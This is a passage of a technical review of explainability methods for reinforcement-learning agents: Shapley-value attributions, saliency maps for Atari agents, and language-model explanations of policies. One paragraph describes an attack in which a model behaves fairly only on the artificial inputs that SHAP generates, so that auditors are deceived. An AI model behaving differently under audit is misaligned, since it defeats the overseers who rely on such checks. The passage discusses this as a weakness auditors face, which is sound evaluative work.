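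This equal split assumes that the car could use the distance to work out where to turn. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that makes the same turns when both features are visible but ignores distance. It follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and turns at random otherwise. At the second junction, this car's expected return stays at 4 when it knows only the distance, so the outcome shares are 5 for direction and 0 for distance.

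A feature can also have a negative share of the outcome, as the row does in another of their examples. An agent on a small grid loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The correct route is east from square 1 to square 2, then north through two more squares to the goal. From square 2, the agent's return is 7. If it knows only its column, it still always goes north from square 2, because north is right in every square it visits in that column, and its return stays at 7. If it knows only its row, it might be in square 1, so it sometimes tries to go east and its expected return falls to 6.5. With neither feature, its expected return is 6.83.

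The column's share is therefore ½[(7 − 6.83) + (7 − 6.5)], or about 0.33, and the row's share is ½[(6.5 − 6.83) + (7 − 7)], or about −0.17. Knowing the row is harmful only when the column is missing. The agent normally knows both, so it wouldn't do better without its row sensor.

### What SHAP shows about a value network

SHAP is a widely used Python package that estimates Shapley values for any model's output. Researchers have often run it on an agent's value function and treated the features with large Shapley values as the important ones. But this only explains the value function's predictions, and Beechey and colleagues show that it can be wrong about both the agent's behaviour and its outcomes.

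In the noughts and crosses game described earlier, every square gets a prediction share of zero, even though the agent must block a line or lose. The characteristic function for prediction averages the value estimate over positions, and since that estimate is zero in every position, revealing a square never changes the average. The characteristic function for the outcome does change. When the opponent's two marks are hidden, the agent averages its moves over positions where other moves were correct, so it sometimes fails to block and loses a point.

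The opposite error is also possible. The 2023 paper describes a grid of four squares where the best action is always to go north. The value of going north is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row, averaging 8.5. In a bottom square, learning the row lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8 whether or not the agent already knows the column, so the row's share is −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it knows, so hiding the row changes neither its behaviour nor its return.

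For an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values, a partial remedy is to use the linearity of Shapley values and attribute the difference between two actions' Q-values instead of a single Q-value. In the four-square grid, going east wastes one move, so north is worth exactly 1 point more than east in every square. Because this difference is constant, every feature gets zero, which matches the agent's behaviour. This doesn't help with a PPO agent, whose value network isn't used to choose actions.

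Even the sign of a prediction share can mislead. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive share in the explanations of the agent's next guess and its outcome, because it narrows the choice to two codes. But its share of the prediction is strongly negative, because learning that neither letter was correct would have left only BB. An analyst who saw only the prediction explanation might conclude that the clue hurt the agent.

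Some work still does not make these distinctions. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes its state-feature attributions from the value critic. Qian and colleagues describe the SVERL papers as applying SHAP to value functions, although both papers argue that such explanations do not show how features affect an agent's behaviour or return. Running SHAP on a value network is still a reasonable way to investigate the network itself, for example to find which inputs make its estimates too high.

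### Conditional and marginal removal

SVERL is usually defined with conditional removal, which fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. The main alternative, used by SHAP's most common methods, is marginal removal, which takes the missing features from a randomly chosen state, whether or not they fit the known ones. The two methods can give very different attributions for the same policy.

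Consider the warehouse robot that learned to slow for yellow floor stripes instead of for workers. Suppose that half of its recorded states contain both a worker and stripes, and the other half contain neither. The table compares this robot with one that slows only for workers, and gives each feature's share of the probability of slowing when both are present:

| Robot slows for | Conditional: stripes | Conditional: worker | Marginal: stripes | Marginal: worker |
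|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Workers only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under conditional removal, a worker's presence implies stripes, so either feature is enough to predict that the robot will slow down. The worker gets half the credit even if the policy never uses that input, and the attributions are the same for the safe robot and the dangerous one. Marginal removal samples the stripes independently of the worker, so the attributions clearly differ between the two robots.

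But marginal removal requires evaluating the policy in states missing from its records. Let a be the policy's probability of slowing for stripes without a worker, and b its probability of slowing for a worker without stripes. If it always slows when both are present and never when both are absent, the marginal shares are (1 + a − b)/4 for the stripes and (1 + b − a)/4 for the worker. The split depends entirely on the policy's behavior in two situations the robot has never encountered, where a neural network's output may be close to arbitrary.

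This is a problem when those situations could not happen. A worker can step out where there are no stripes, so the robot's response there matters, even if it is arbitrary. But marginal removal can also create impossible combinations. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data that pairs "never married" with "husband". For the robot, marginal removal might combine two identical successive positions with a reading of full speed. The policy's output for such an input is no evidence of how it will behave in the warehouse, yet it still affects the shares.

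Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22. They point out that someone can exploit the impossible inputs to hide what a model does. In an attack they describe, a model discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so its explanations look fair. The same trick should work for a policy, so marginal shares are weak evidence if the developer had a reason to deceive the auditor.

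Conditional removal is also difficult in practice, because the analyst needs to know how the missing features vary given every possible set of known ones. Estimating this requires another model, which has its own errors. Looking up matching states in the records doesn't work when the readings are continuous. If a battery reading of 73.412% occurs only once, it identifies the state and therefore the action, so it gets credit for the choice even if the policy ignores the battery.

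Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional shares change when the analyst adds a redundant feature. If a second camera records the same stripes, any one of the three features is enough to predict that the robot will slow down, so each gets 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The two cameras together get 0.33, and the worker's share falls from 0.25 to 0.17, although the robot behaves as before.

Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional removal should be the default. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is correct and that attempts to improve SHAP by making it conditional are flawed. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional removal. They argue that neural networks use almost every input to some extent, so guaranteeing zero credit for unused features matters little in practice. They also argue that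 a policy's response to an undefined state has no clear meaning.

Both approaches can be right because they answer different questions. Marginal shares show which inputs the policy responds to, which is usually what a safety auditor needs. Conditional shares show which inputs carry information about what the policy will do, so they can reveal that its choices follow a sensitive characteristic it never observes directly, through a correlated feature. *Null importance* (2026), which distinguishes statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance, argues that such differences in definition often matter more than differences between algorithms.

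Calculating both the conditional and marginal shares is a useful check. If the worker has a conditional share of 0.25 and a marginal share of zero, the auditor cannot use the records to separate the worker from something else the robot responds to, and should test the robot with a worker away from the stripes.

A third approach is to train the agent to handle missing features, so they don't need to be filled in. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) did this for the board game Connect Four by randomly hiding the colours of some pieces during training. Beechey and colleagues object that, to keep training stable, the method limits how many features it hides, whereas Shapley values require every possible subset. The method also has to be part of the original training, because an agent trained in the usual way would not have learned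 to treat a special value as "unknown" and might well treat a battery reading of zero as an empty battery.

### Causal shares on a robot arm

Causal Shapley values are a compromise that uses knowledge of which features influence which others. When the analyst fixes a feature, the features it influences change accordingly, but the features that influence it do not.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares this method with SHAP's marginal one on a real robot arm that had learned to move a lever to a target angle. The policy takes eight inputs: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its outputs are a movement for each joint and a command to open or close the gripper. The researchers recorded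 15 episodes and explained the policy's actions at three moments, one each while the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

While the arm was pulling, the marginal method gave the two distances more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. The causal method gave more to the joint angles. Moving a joint moves the gripper and changes both distances, so the causal method passes some of the distances' credit back to the joints. At the moment of grasping, the causal method gave the lever's current angle the lowest share overall. Remman and colleagues find this curious, because controlling the arm requires knowing where the lever is. They suggest that the lever's credit had gone to features earlier in the causal order.

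The researchers had to supply that order themselves, and their software could not represent it exactly. They had to put the target angle first even though it influences none of the other features. Both methods gave it similar shares, so its placement probably did little harm. Because of the software, they also had to treat the joint angles as influencing the gripper's opening, which they acknowledge is not necessarily true.

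They conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition. But an intuitive explanation is not necessarily faithful, and they did not change any joint angles to test which method better predicted the arm's response. The right method also depends on the user's problem. A technician worried about a faulty sensor needs to know what happens if the number sent to the policy changes while the arm stays still, which is a marginal question. An engineer who wants to know how the arm would act from a different posture needs to know what happens when the joint moves and the distances change with it.

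### Compressed air in a factory

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used SHAP to check a PPO agent that controls a tool factory's compressed-air system, which has three 30-kilowatt compressors. At each step the agent reads the air pressure, a short forecast of demand and the compressors' current output levels, then sets new levels. The researchers trained it in a simulator built from about two weeks of factory measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller.

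They applied SHAP to the policy network, so the attributions explain the policy's actions. They explained 120 states against a background of 1,024 others, all randomly sampled. Pressure had the largest average share of the attribution in every version of the system they tested, and the forecast for the next five seconds usually came second. Gradients gave a similar ranking except with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where SHAP ranked one compressor's current level above the first forecast value and gradients ranked it below.

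This is good evidence that the agent relies on sensible inputs, but two choices limit what we can learn from the shares. First, Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of the agent's outputs. If high pressure made the agent turn one compressor up and another down by the same amount, pressure would get no credit for either change. Second, the random sampling may have ignored how pressure depends on demand and on what the compressors are doing. If so, many of the sampled states could not occur in the factory.

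Averaging over states can also hide a feature's influence, because positive and negative shares cancel. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's conditional share of an action's probability always averages to zero over the states the agent visits. In the road-sign example, direction contributes +0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Bezold and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging absolute values, which shows how much pressure matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output. To see which it does, they plotted the individual shares against the pressure readings. They also held the pressure fixed and gradually raised the forecast, and at lower pressures the agent increased its output and brought in additional compressors. This test needs no assumption about missing features.

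The researchers also explained an agent that had trained for only five rounds. Its most influential input was one compressor's current level, ahead of the pressure. They conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. That seems too strong, since one of the main reasons to explain a bad policy is to find out that it relies on the wrong input.

### From shares to reasons

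Shapley values don't explain why a feature has a particular share of the outcome, and it is easy to invent a reason. In a small version of Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that some unopened squares containing mines had negative shares of the outcome. One possible reason was that observing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. To test this, they calculated how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open it. The contributions were positive, as predicted, but the negative shares alone had not guaranteed this.

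The 2023 paper explained why a simulated taxi's north–south position contributed more to its return than its east–west position, based on where the taxi might wrongly try to pick up a passenger. The 2025 paper reports that the two values had been accidentally swapped. The explanation had considered only some of the possible combinations of known features, so the wrong numbers seemed reasonable even to the people who had devised the method.

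Users of these explanations face the same risk. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differed mainly in how they filled in missing features. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of a model's risk score. No version made their decisions more accurate than the score alone, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The models predicted risk and did not control anything, so the result may not carry over exactly to people supervising a robot.

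## Saliency maps for policies that act on images

An agent that plays Atari video games typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. This is far too many for exact Shapley values, and no single pixel means much to a person. For such agents, analysts usually make a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image on which the network's output depends most by some measure. The maps take little compute and are easy to look at, but people tend to see objects and intentions in them that experiments do not always confirm.

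### Gradients and blurred patches

The quickest maps to compute use gradients, because one backward pass through the network gives the output's sensitivity to every pixel. The output can be the log-probability of an action, to study behaviour, or the value estimate, to study prediction. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) computes both kinds of map to compare two network designs, and marks each pixel whose rescaled gradient exceeds 0.1. Gradient maps are often noisy, so *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the gradients over 20 copies of the image, each with random noise added.

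A gradient can also describe a change to the pixels that corresponds to nothing in the game. For this reason, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch at a time and measured the effect. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The mask M is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The patch's score for the policy is

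S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of the network's raw action scores, before it converts them to probabilities. For the value network, the score is half the squared change in V. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 extra runs of the network. They preferred blurring to covering the patch with a grey square, because a square adds edges that were not there before.

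They also tested the method on agents they had deliberately trained to rely on one feature. They added "hint" pixels to the top of each frame, showing which action an expert agent would take, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hints. They could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. In a survey of 31 students, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

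This is good evidence that the maps can expose an agent that relies on an artificial signal in a fixed place. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that this is also the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map. Greydanus and colleagues did not check their accounts of the agents' strategies in this way.

### Isolating the chosen action

The blur score adds up changes over all the actions, including changes that make no difference to the choice. Suppose the warehouse robot has Q-values of 2 for the ramp, 1 for the corridor and 0 for waiting, and a worker is standing in the corridor. The table shows what might happen when an analyst blurs three parts of the camera image. Its last two columns apply the formula above to the Q-values and compare it with a refinement called SARFA:

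| Blurred patch | Q(ramp) | Q(corridor) | Q(wait) | Blur score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Battery light | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Foot of the ramp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Worker | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.65 |

Blurring the battery light lowers every Q-value by 1, which does not change how the robot ranks its actions, yet the light's blur score is three times that of the foot of the ramp.

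Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA to avoid this. It first converts the Q-values to relative preferences with the softmax function, which ignores any amount added to all of them equally. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's preference after the change. A second term, K = 1/(1 + D), is lower when the change alters the preferences among the other actions, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much those preferences shift. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

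S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

At the foot of the ramp, the preference for the ramp falls from 0.67 to 0.42. The preference between the other two actions stays the same, so K is 1 and the score is 0.39.

In an example from Puri and colleagues, the chess engine Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but older methods highlight it because removing it makes every move worse. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different move but doesn't change the value of the move Stockfish chose. SARFA gives both the queen and the pawn a low score.

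It is debatable whether SARFA should lower the pawn's score. The worker in the corridor also affects the robot's choice by making the alternative worse, and is the reason the robot takes the ramp. SARFA lowers the worker's score only slightly here because there are few other actions. If there were 30 equally good alternatives and perturbing a patch raised the value of just one, that patch could never score more than about 0.37. Δp alone is a better guide to why the robot doesn't take the corridor.

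Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. The players solved 72% with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with blur-score maps. They solved 25% with maps by Iyer and colleagues, which show how much the chosen move's Q-value falls when a piece is removed. Puri and colleagues describe these last maps as marginally better than none, but players solved far fewer puzzles with them. The results show that SARFA gives useful hints about chess, but they are weaker evidence about how Stockfish chooses its moves, since a map could help players by marking the pieces that matter in the position, whether or not the engine's choice depended on them.

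### Turning a map into a testable claim

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce behind it and score quickly. Greydanus and colleagues saw the value network's saliency map highlight the site of a future tunnel and concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode".

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test such conclusions. From a pool of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims equated the highlighted area with the agent's focus, and 40 also suggested an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

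To make claims testable, they proposed a standard form: a set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. The tunnel claim then becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, so it moves the paddle to send the ball there". If this is true, a tunnel somewhere else should be just as salient.

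Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this kind using Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can change the game itself as well as the picture. They made gradient maps, blur maps and maps based on hiding whole objects.

To test the highlight on the tunnel, they slid the wall of bricks sideways. The highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, whether or not they mirrored the ball and paddle too. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels did not hold.

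The second test used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide for repeating a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, so its behaviour probably depended on the score display. But the highlight on the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. An analyst could not have used the map to tell which changes would reduce the reward most.

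The third claim was that enemies become salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues got this impression from watching the maps. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency correlated significantly with distance in the expected direction for only one of the five enemies, and the correlation was weak (−0.28). The researchers also moved enemies closer or further away and found no effect on saliency.

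The researchers conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. Their experiments support this, but don't show whether the maps were inaccurate or people misinterpreted them. In the Breakout test, they measured what the map highlighted but not where the agent sent the ball. The agent may well have been aiming at that one tunnel on that side of the screen, in which case the original map was accurate and only the general conclusion drawn from it was wrong.

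Papers still differ in how much they infer from saliency. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) interprets high saliency for a target's coordinates as evidence of the agent's "precision and intent". *STAR* (2026), which studies robots that follow instructions using a camera, makes a narrower claim. It measures how strongly the robot's movement depends on the pixels of the object it should handle, and masks the object in a separate test.

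### Why a highlighted object may not matter

A saliency map highlights regions of an image, but a region can contain several objects, and the map doesn't show which of them the policy responds to. For example, suppose a warehouse robot slows for yellow floor stripes but not for workers. When a worker stands on the stripes, a blur centred on the worker also covers the stripes, so the robot's output changes. The map then highlights the area around the worker, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the robot has learned to recognise people.

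If the analyst tests this by moving the worker off the stripes, the worker should stay the same distance from the robot, because otherwise a change in speed might be due to distance. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it also alters something else relevant.

A patch can also be salient without affecting which action the agent chooses, because the blur score rises whenever the network's outputs change. A blurred or blacked-out frame may be an image the game could never produce, which causes the same problem as the impossible states created by marginal removal.

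The absence of a highlight is just as hard to interpret. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, their agent's saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was carrying out a precise sequence of moves. But the agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurred only the current one, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from the earlier frames. Changing the ball's path mid-rally would help distinguish the two explanations.

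### Randomised weights and revealed pixels

Atrey's approach requires a person to formulate each claim. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) looked for tests that a computer could run on thousands of maps. They trained Q-learning agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods: the blur score, SARFA and three from image classification. Occlusion covers one square at a time and measures the chosen action's Q-value. RISE applies many random masks and averages the results. LIME divides the image into regions, deletes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

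The first test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on. After each step, they made a new map and compared it with the original, using 1,000 states from each game. A map that stays the same as the weights become random cannot faithfully explain what the network learned.

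The blur score failed at the first step, when the researchers randomised the output layer. Its maps changed relatively little, although this layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's output made the maps much more sensitive to the weights. Huber and colleagues think the original formula detects a general disturbance across all the outputs. This is plausible because squaring and adding the changes over many actions mostly measures how far the last layer's inputs moved, and random weights roughly preserve that distance.

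LIME's maps also looked suspiciously similar before and after the weights changed on one of three similarity measures. This is probably harmless, because LIME uses the same regions both times, so the edges in its maps stay in the same places.

The second test, an insertion test, starts with a completely hidden image and reveals 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output for the chosen action should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues did not use the reverse procedure, a deletion test, because hiding pixels is too similar to the way these methods make their maps. They measured both the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the advantage, which reflects the choice between actions. They tried hiding pixels both with black and with random noise.

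The 2021 version of the paper gives these average scores for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Output | Hidden with | Occlusion | Blur score | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value | Noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage | Black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage | Noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

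SARFA had the best score for the advantage when the test used black and the worst when it used noise, where even a random map did better. This is because SARFA made its maps by blacking out patches. When it blurred them instead, its score on the noise test rose to 1.12, but its score on the black test fell to about that of a random map. Occlusion behaved similarly when it used grey instead of black. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures.

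No method was best everywhere, so an analyst has to decide which output to explain and what kind of missing information matters. Most methods regularly highlighted Pac-Man's displayed score, which is a good indicator of how well the game is going. SARFA did not highlight it in any map the researchers looked at, presumably because the score gives little information about which way to turn. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists similar choices that affect deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers: the size of the patches, what replaces them and which output the test measures.

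### Matching actions or matching rewards

Some newer methods produce the map by training a second network to mask as much of the image as possible without changing the agent's action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that preserving the action is the wrong aim, because an agent learns to collect reward and many different actions can earn the same reward. If a car can avoid a collision by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15, a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may include details that don't affect the outcome.

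Their alternative trains the mask to preserve the reward. It maximises

J = E[−D(r, r̃)] − α‖m‖₁

where r is the reward for the agent's original action, r̃ is the reward for its action when it sees only the masked image, and D measures the distance between them. The last term penalises large masks m, with α setting the strength of the penalty. Because the environment provides no gradient from reward back to action, Yang and colleagues train the mask by reinforcement learning.

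Yang and colleagues compared action-matching and reward-matching masks in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping to the right-hand side of the lane. The lane has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. The action-matching mask highlighted all three lines, while the reward-matching mask mostly highlighted the right white line. They then removed one line at a time and let the agent drive. The agent did about as well without the yellow line and slightly worse without the left white line, but its return fell sharply without the right white line.

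They ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, they trained an agent on a road with no yellow line, and the action-matching mask still highlighted the yellow line. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train a mask that matched actions. It also highlighted the yellow line, so the difference came from the mask's objective, not the training method.

These results show that the yellow line has little effect on the agent's return, but it may still affect the agent's steering. Yang and colleagues found that actions were harder to reproduce from masked images when the yellow line was missing, and easier when they added two more. The line may therefore belong in a faithful explanation of the agent's behaviour but not in an explanation of the outcome, like the sign at the first junction in the road-sign example. The agent trained without the line does not settle whether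 the line affects steering either, because a network can respond to something it never saw in training.

Matching reward can also hide what a safety auditor is looking for. If slowing down doesn't reduce the warehouse robot's reward, a reward-matching mask can leave out the yellow stripes, even though the robot slows whenever they appear. The basic version uses only the next reward, so in games where most steps give no reward, an empty mask matches perfectly on those steps. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that adds up the rewards over several steps. With ten steps, it highlighted parts of the lines further ahead.

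In three Atari games, agents that saw only the masked images scored about the same whether the masks were designed to match rewards or actions. In Enduro, a racing game, they averaged 2,802 with reward-matching masks and 2,755 with action-matching masks, compared with 1,741 for a perturbation method and 820 for a gradient method. Yang and colleagues accept that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using both approaches together.

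### Masks that contrast one action with another

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisionMask, which again matches the agent's actions but produces a separate mask for every available action. During training, the agent stays fixed, and the mask for the chosen action must make it choose that action, while masks for other actions must push it away from that choice. Training also rewards masks when the remaining pixels make all actions equally likely, because those pixels should give the agent no information.

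Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent took its original action on 95.9% of images masked by VisionMask. The next-best method, a learned mask designed for image classifiers, reached 92.2%, while the blur score and SARFA both reached 16.9%. VisionMask also had the best insertion score in every environment and the best deletion score in all but Super Mario Bros, where RISE did slightly better.

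The first of these measures favours VisionMask, because VisionMask is trained to keep the agent's action the same. The blur score and SARFA rate patches separately and do not look for a set of pixels that is sufficient for the choice. Here too, the scores depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, using black instead of the game's background colour lowered VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved its deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8, where lower is better.

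The paper's examples of removing objects are more informative about particular decisions. Mario moved left when a piranha plant was ahead, and VisionMask highlighted the plant. When the researchers removed the plant, Mario jumped right. In Seaquest, removing a highlighted shark made the submarine stop firing. These are selected cases, but they test whether the object affects the action, which a highlight alone cannot show.

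To test saliency methods against a known mechanism, Maier and colleagues rewrote the Atari console as a differentiable program. It reproduces the memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tried, and every step of its operation is known. An analyst could use a saliency method to identify which byte of memory produced a pixel, then check the result. So far they have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that passed would still need to be tested on trained networks, which may work quite differently from a console.

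### What people gain from the maps

More than 89% of the 63 people in VisionMask's user study said its maps helped them understand the agent's decisions, but the study did not test what they had understood. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a more demanding study with 133 participants and three Pac-Man agents. One agent had trained on the normal score, one only on rewards for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

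Participants watched short clips of each agent. As in the study by Septon and colleagues, some saw selected situations and others random ones. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, made by tracing the network's output back through its layers. Participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

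The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People who saw the selected clips identified the important objects significantly better and were more satisfied. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance in any task, although there were signs that they helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen and compare agents when the clips were random. Most participants did not mention the maps when explaining their answers. One wondered whether it was better for an agent to have "looked" around the board or to concentrate on a small area, which people cannot determine from a saliency map.

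## Explanations in words, including a model's account of itself

Readers of a saliency map have to work out for themselves what a highlight means. A sentence such as "the engineer is going east to clear rubble" is easier to use because it gives a purpose as well as an object. It is also a stronger claim, because the purpose isn't in the image or the network's output, so whoever writes the sentence has to infer it.

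How far to trust an explanation in words depends on where it came from. A language model can describe another agent's policy using data about what that agent does. If the policy is itself a language model, it often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and people read that reasoning as an explanation of the action.

### From recorded behaviour to a sentence

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a surrogate decision tree to imitate the agent's policy, then use a language model to explain decisions from the tree. To explain one decision, a program follows the tree from its root to the action and lists every test on that path. Templates turn each test into a short statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". The language model receives these statements, the action, a description of the environment and three worked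 examples, and writes the explanation. The tree needs training only once, but each explanation requires a new call to the language model, which adds delay.

The method requires an analyst to query the policy, although the paper describes it as using only observed states and actions. DAgger, the algorithm that trains the tree, also collects states that the tree itself reaches and needs the agent's action in each of them, so a fixed log would not be enough.

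Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. They wrote three policies by hand. Search explores every room before doing anything else, Rescue deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, and Fixed follows a set route and ignores both. Because they had written the rules, they knew the true reason for each action and could check the explanations against it. However, none of these policies was a trained neural network, and the reasons for a network's actions may be much harder to put into words.

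### Where the sentence can go wrong

The first errors come from the trees, which do not always match the original policy. Over 5,000 episodes, they chose the same action as the policy 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue game, 78% in Pacman and 75% in a simple navigation task. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the policy disagree. This avoids some false explanations but leaves a quarter of the decisions in the navigation task unexplained, and these may include the unusual ones that an auditor most wants to understand.

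The tree can also choose the right action for a different reason than the robot's. For example, the warehouse robot slows for yellow stripes. If workers and stripes always appear together in its records, a tree that tests for a worker is just as accurate as one that tests for stripes. From the tree that tests for a worker, the language model would write "slowed for a worker", which is true of the tree but not of the robot. If the records don't include stripes, the tree cannot test for them.

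Next, the language model has to choose among the tests and infer a purpose. One of the worked examples in the prompt lists 32 tests for a single move by the engineer. Two of them mention rooms that contain rubble. The human expert who wrote the explanation picked the nearer room and suggested that the engineer is going there to clear it. This is a sensible guess, but the list doesn't state a destination.

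The language model's own assumptions can also get into the text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had north and south the wrong way round for this game, which the researchers corrected in the prompt. Assumptions about what a sensible agent would do are harder to correct. To expose them, Zhang and colleagues used ambiguous states, in which Search and Rescue take the same action now but different actions next. An expert checked by hand whether GPT-4's explanations identified the right strategy, with 20 explanations for each figure:

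| Information about the agent's behaviour | Rescue | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| A sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that any agent in this game would try to rescue people. That assumption was right for Rescue, so GPT-4 scored 70% without any information about the agent's behavior. Testing only sensible agents would have made these explanations look much better than they were.

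Even with the tree, the explanations got the details right less often than the general idea. When a Search agent was heading for a distant target, they identified its strategy 90% of the time but the exact target only 25%.

### Useful explanations that readers cannot check

Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. Explanations based on the tree contained far fewer than the alternatives. Giving GPT-4 a sample of states and actions sometimes produced more hallucinations than giving it nothing, apparently because its answers were more cautious when it had less information.

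In another test, GPT-4 used its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. For the Fixed policy, explanations based on sampled states led to the right prediction 65% of the time, although only 5% of them identified the strategy. GPT-4 had noticed that the agent moved north and south, but not that it was ignoring its surroundings. Explanations based on the tree identified the strategy 80% of the time but led to the right prediction only 40% of the time. An explanation can therefore help someone predict an agent's actions while being wrong about the reasons for them, and it can also get the reasons right but lead to wrong predictions.

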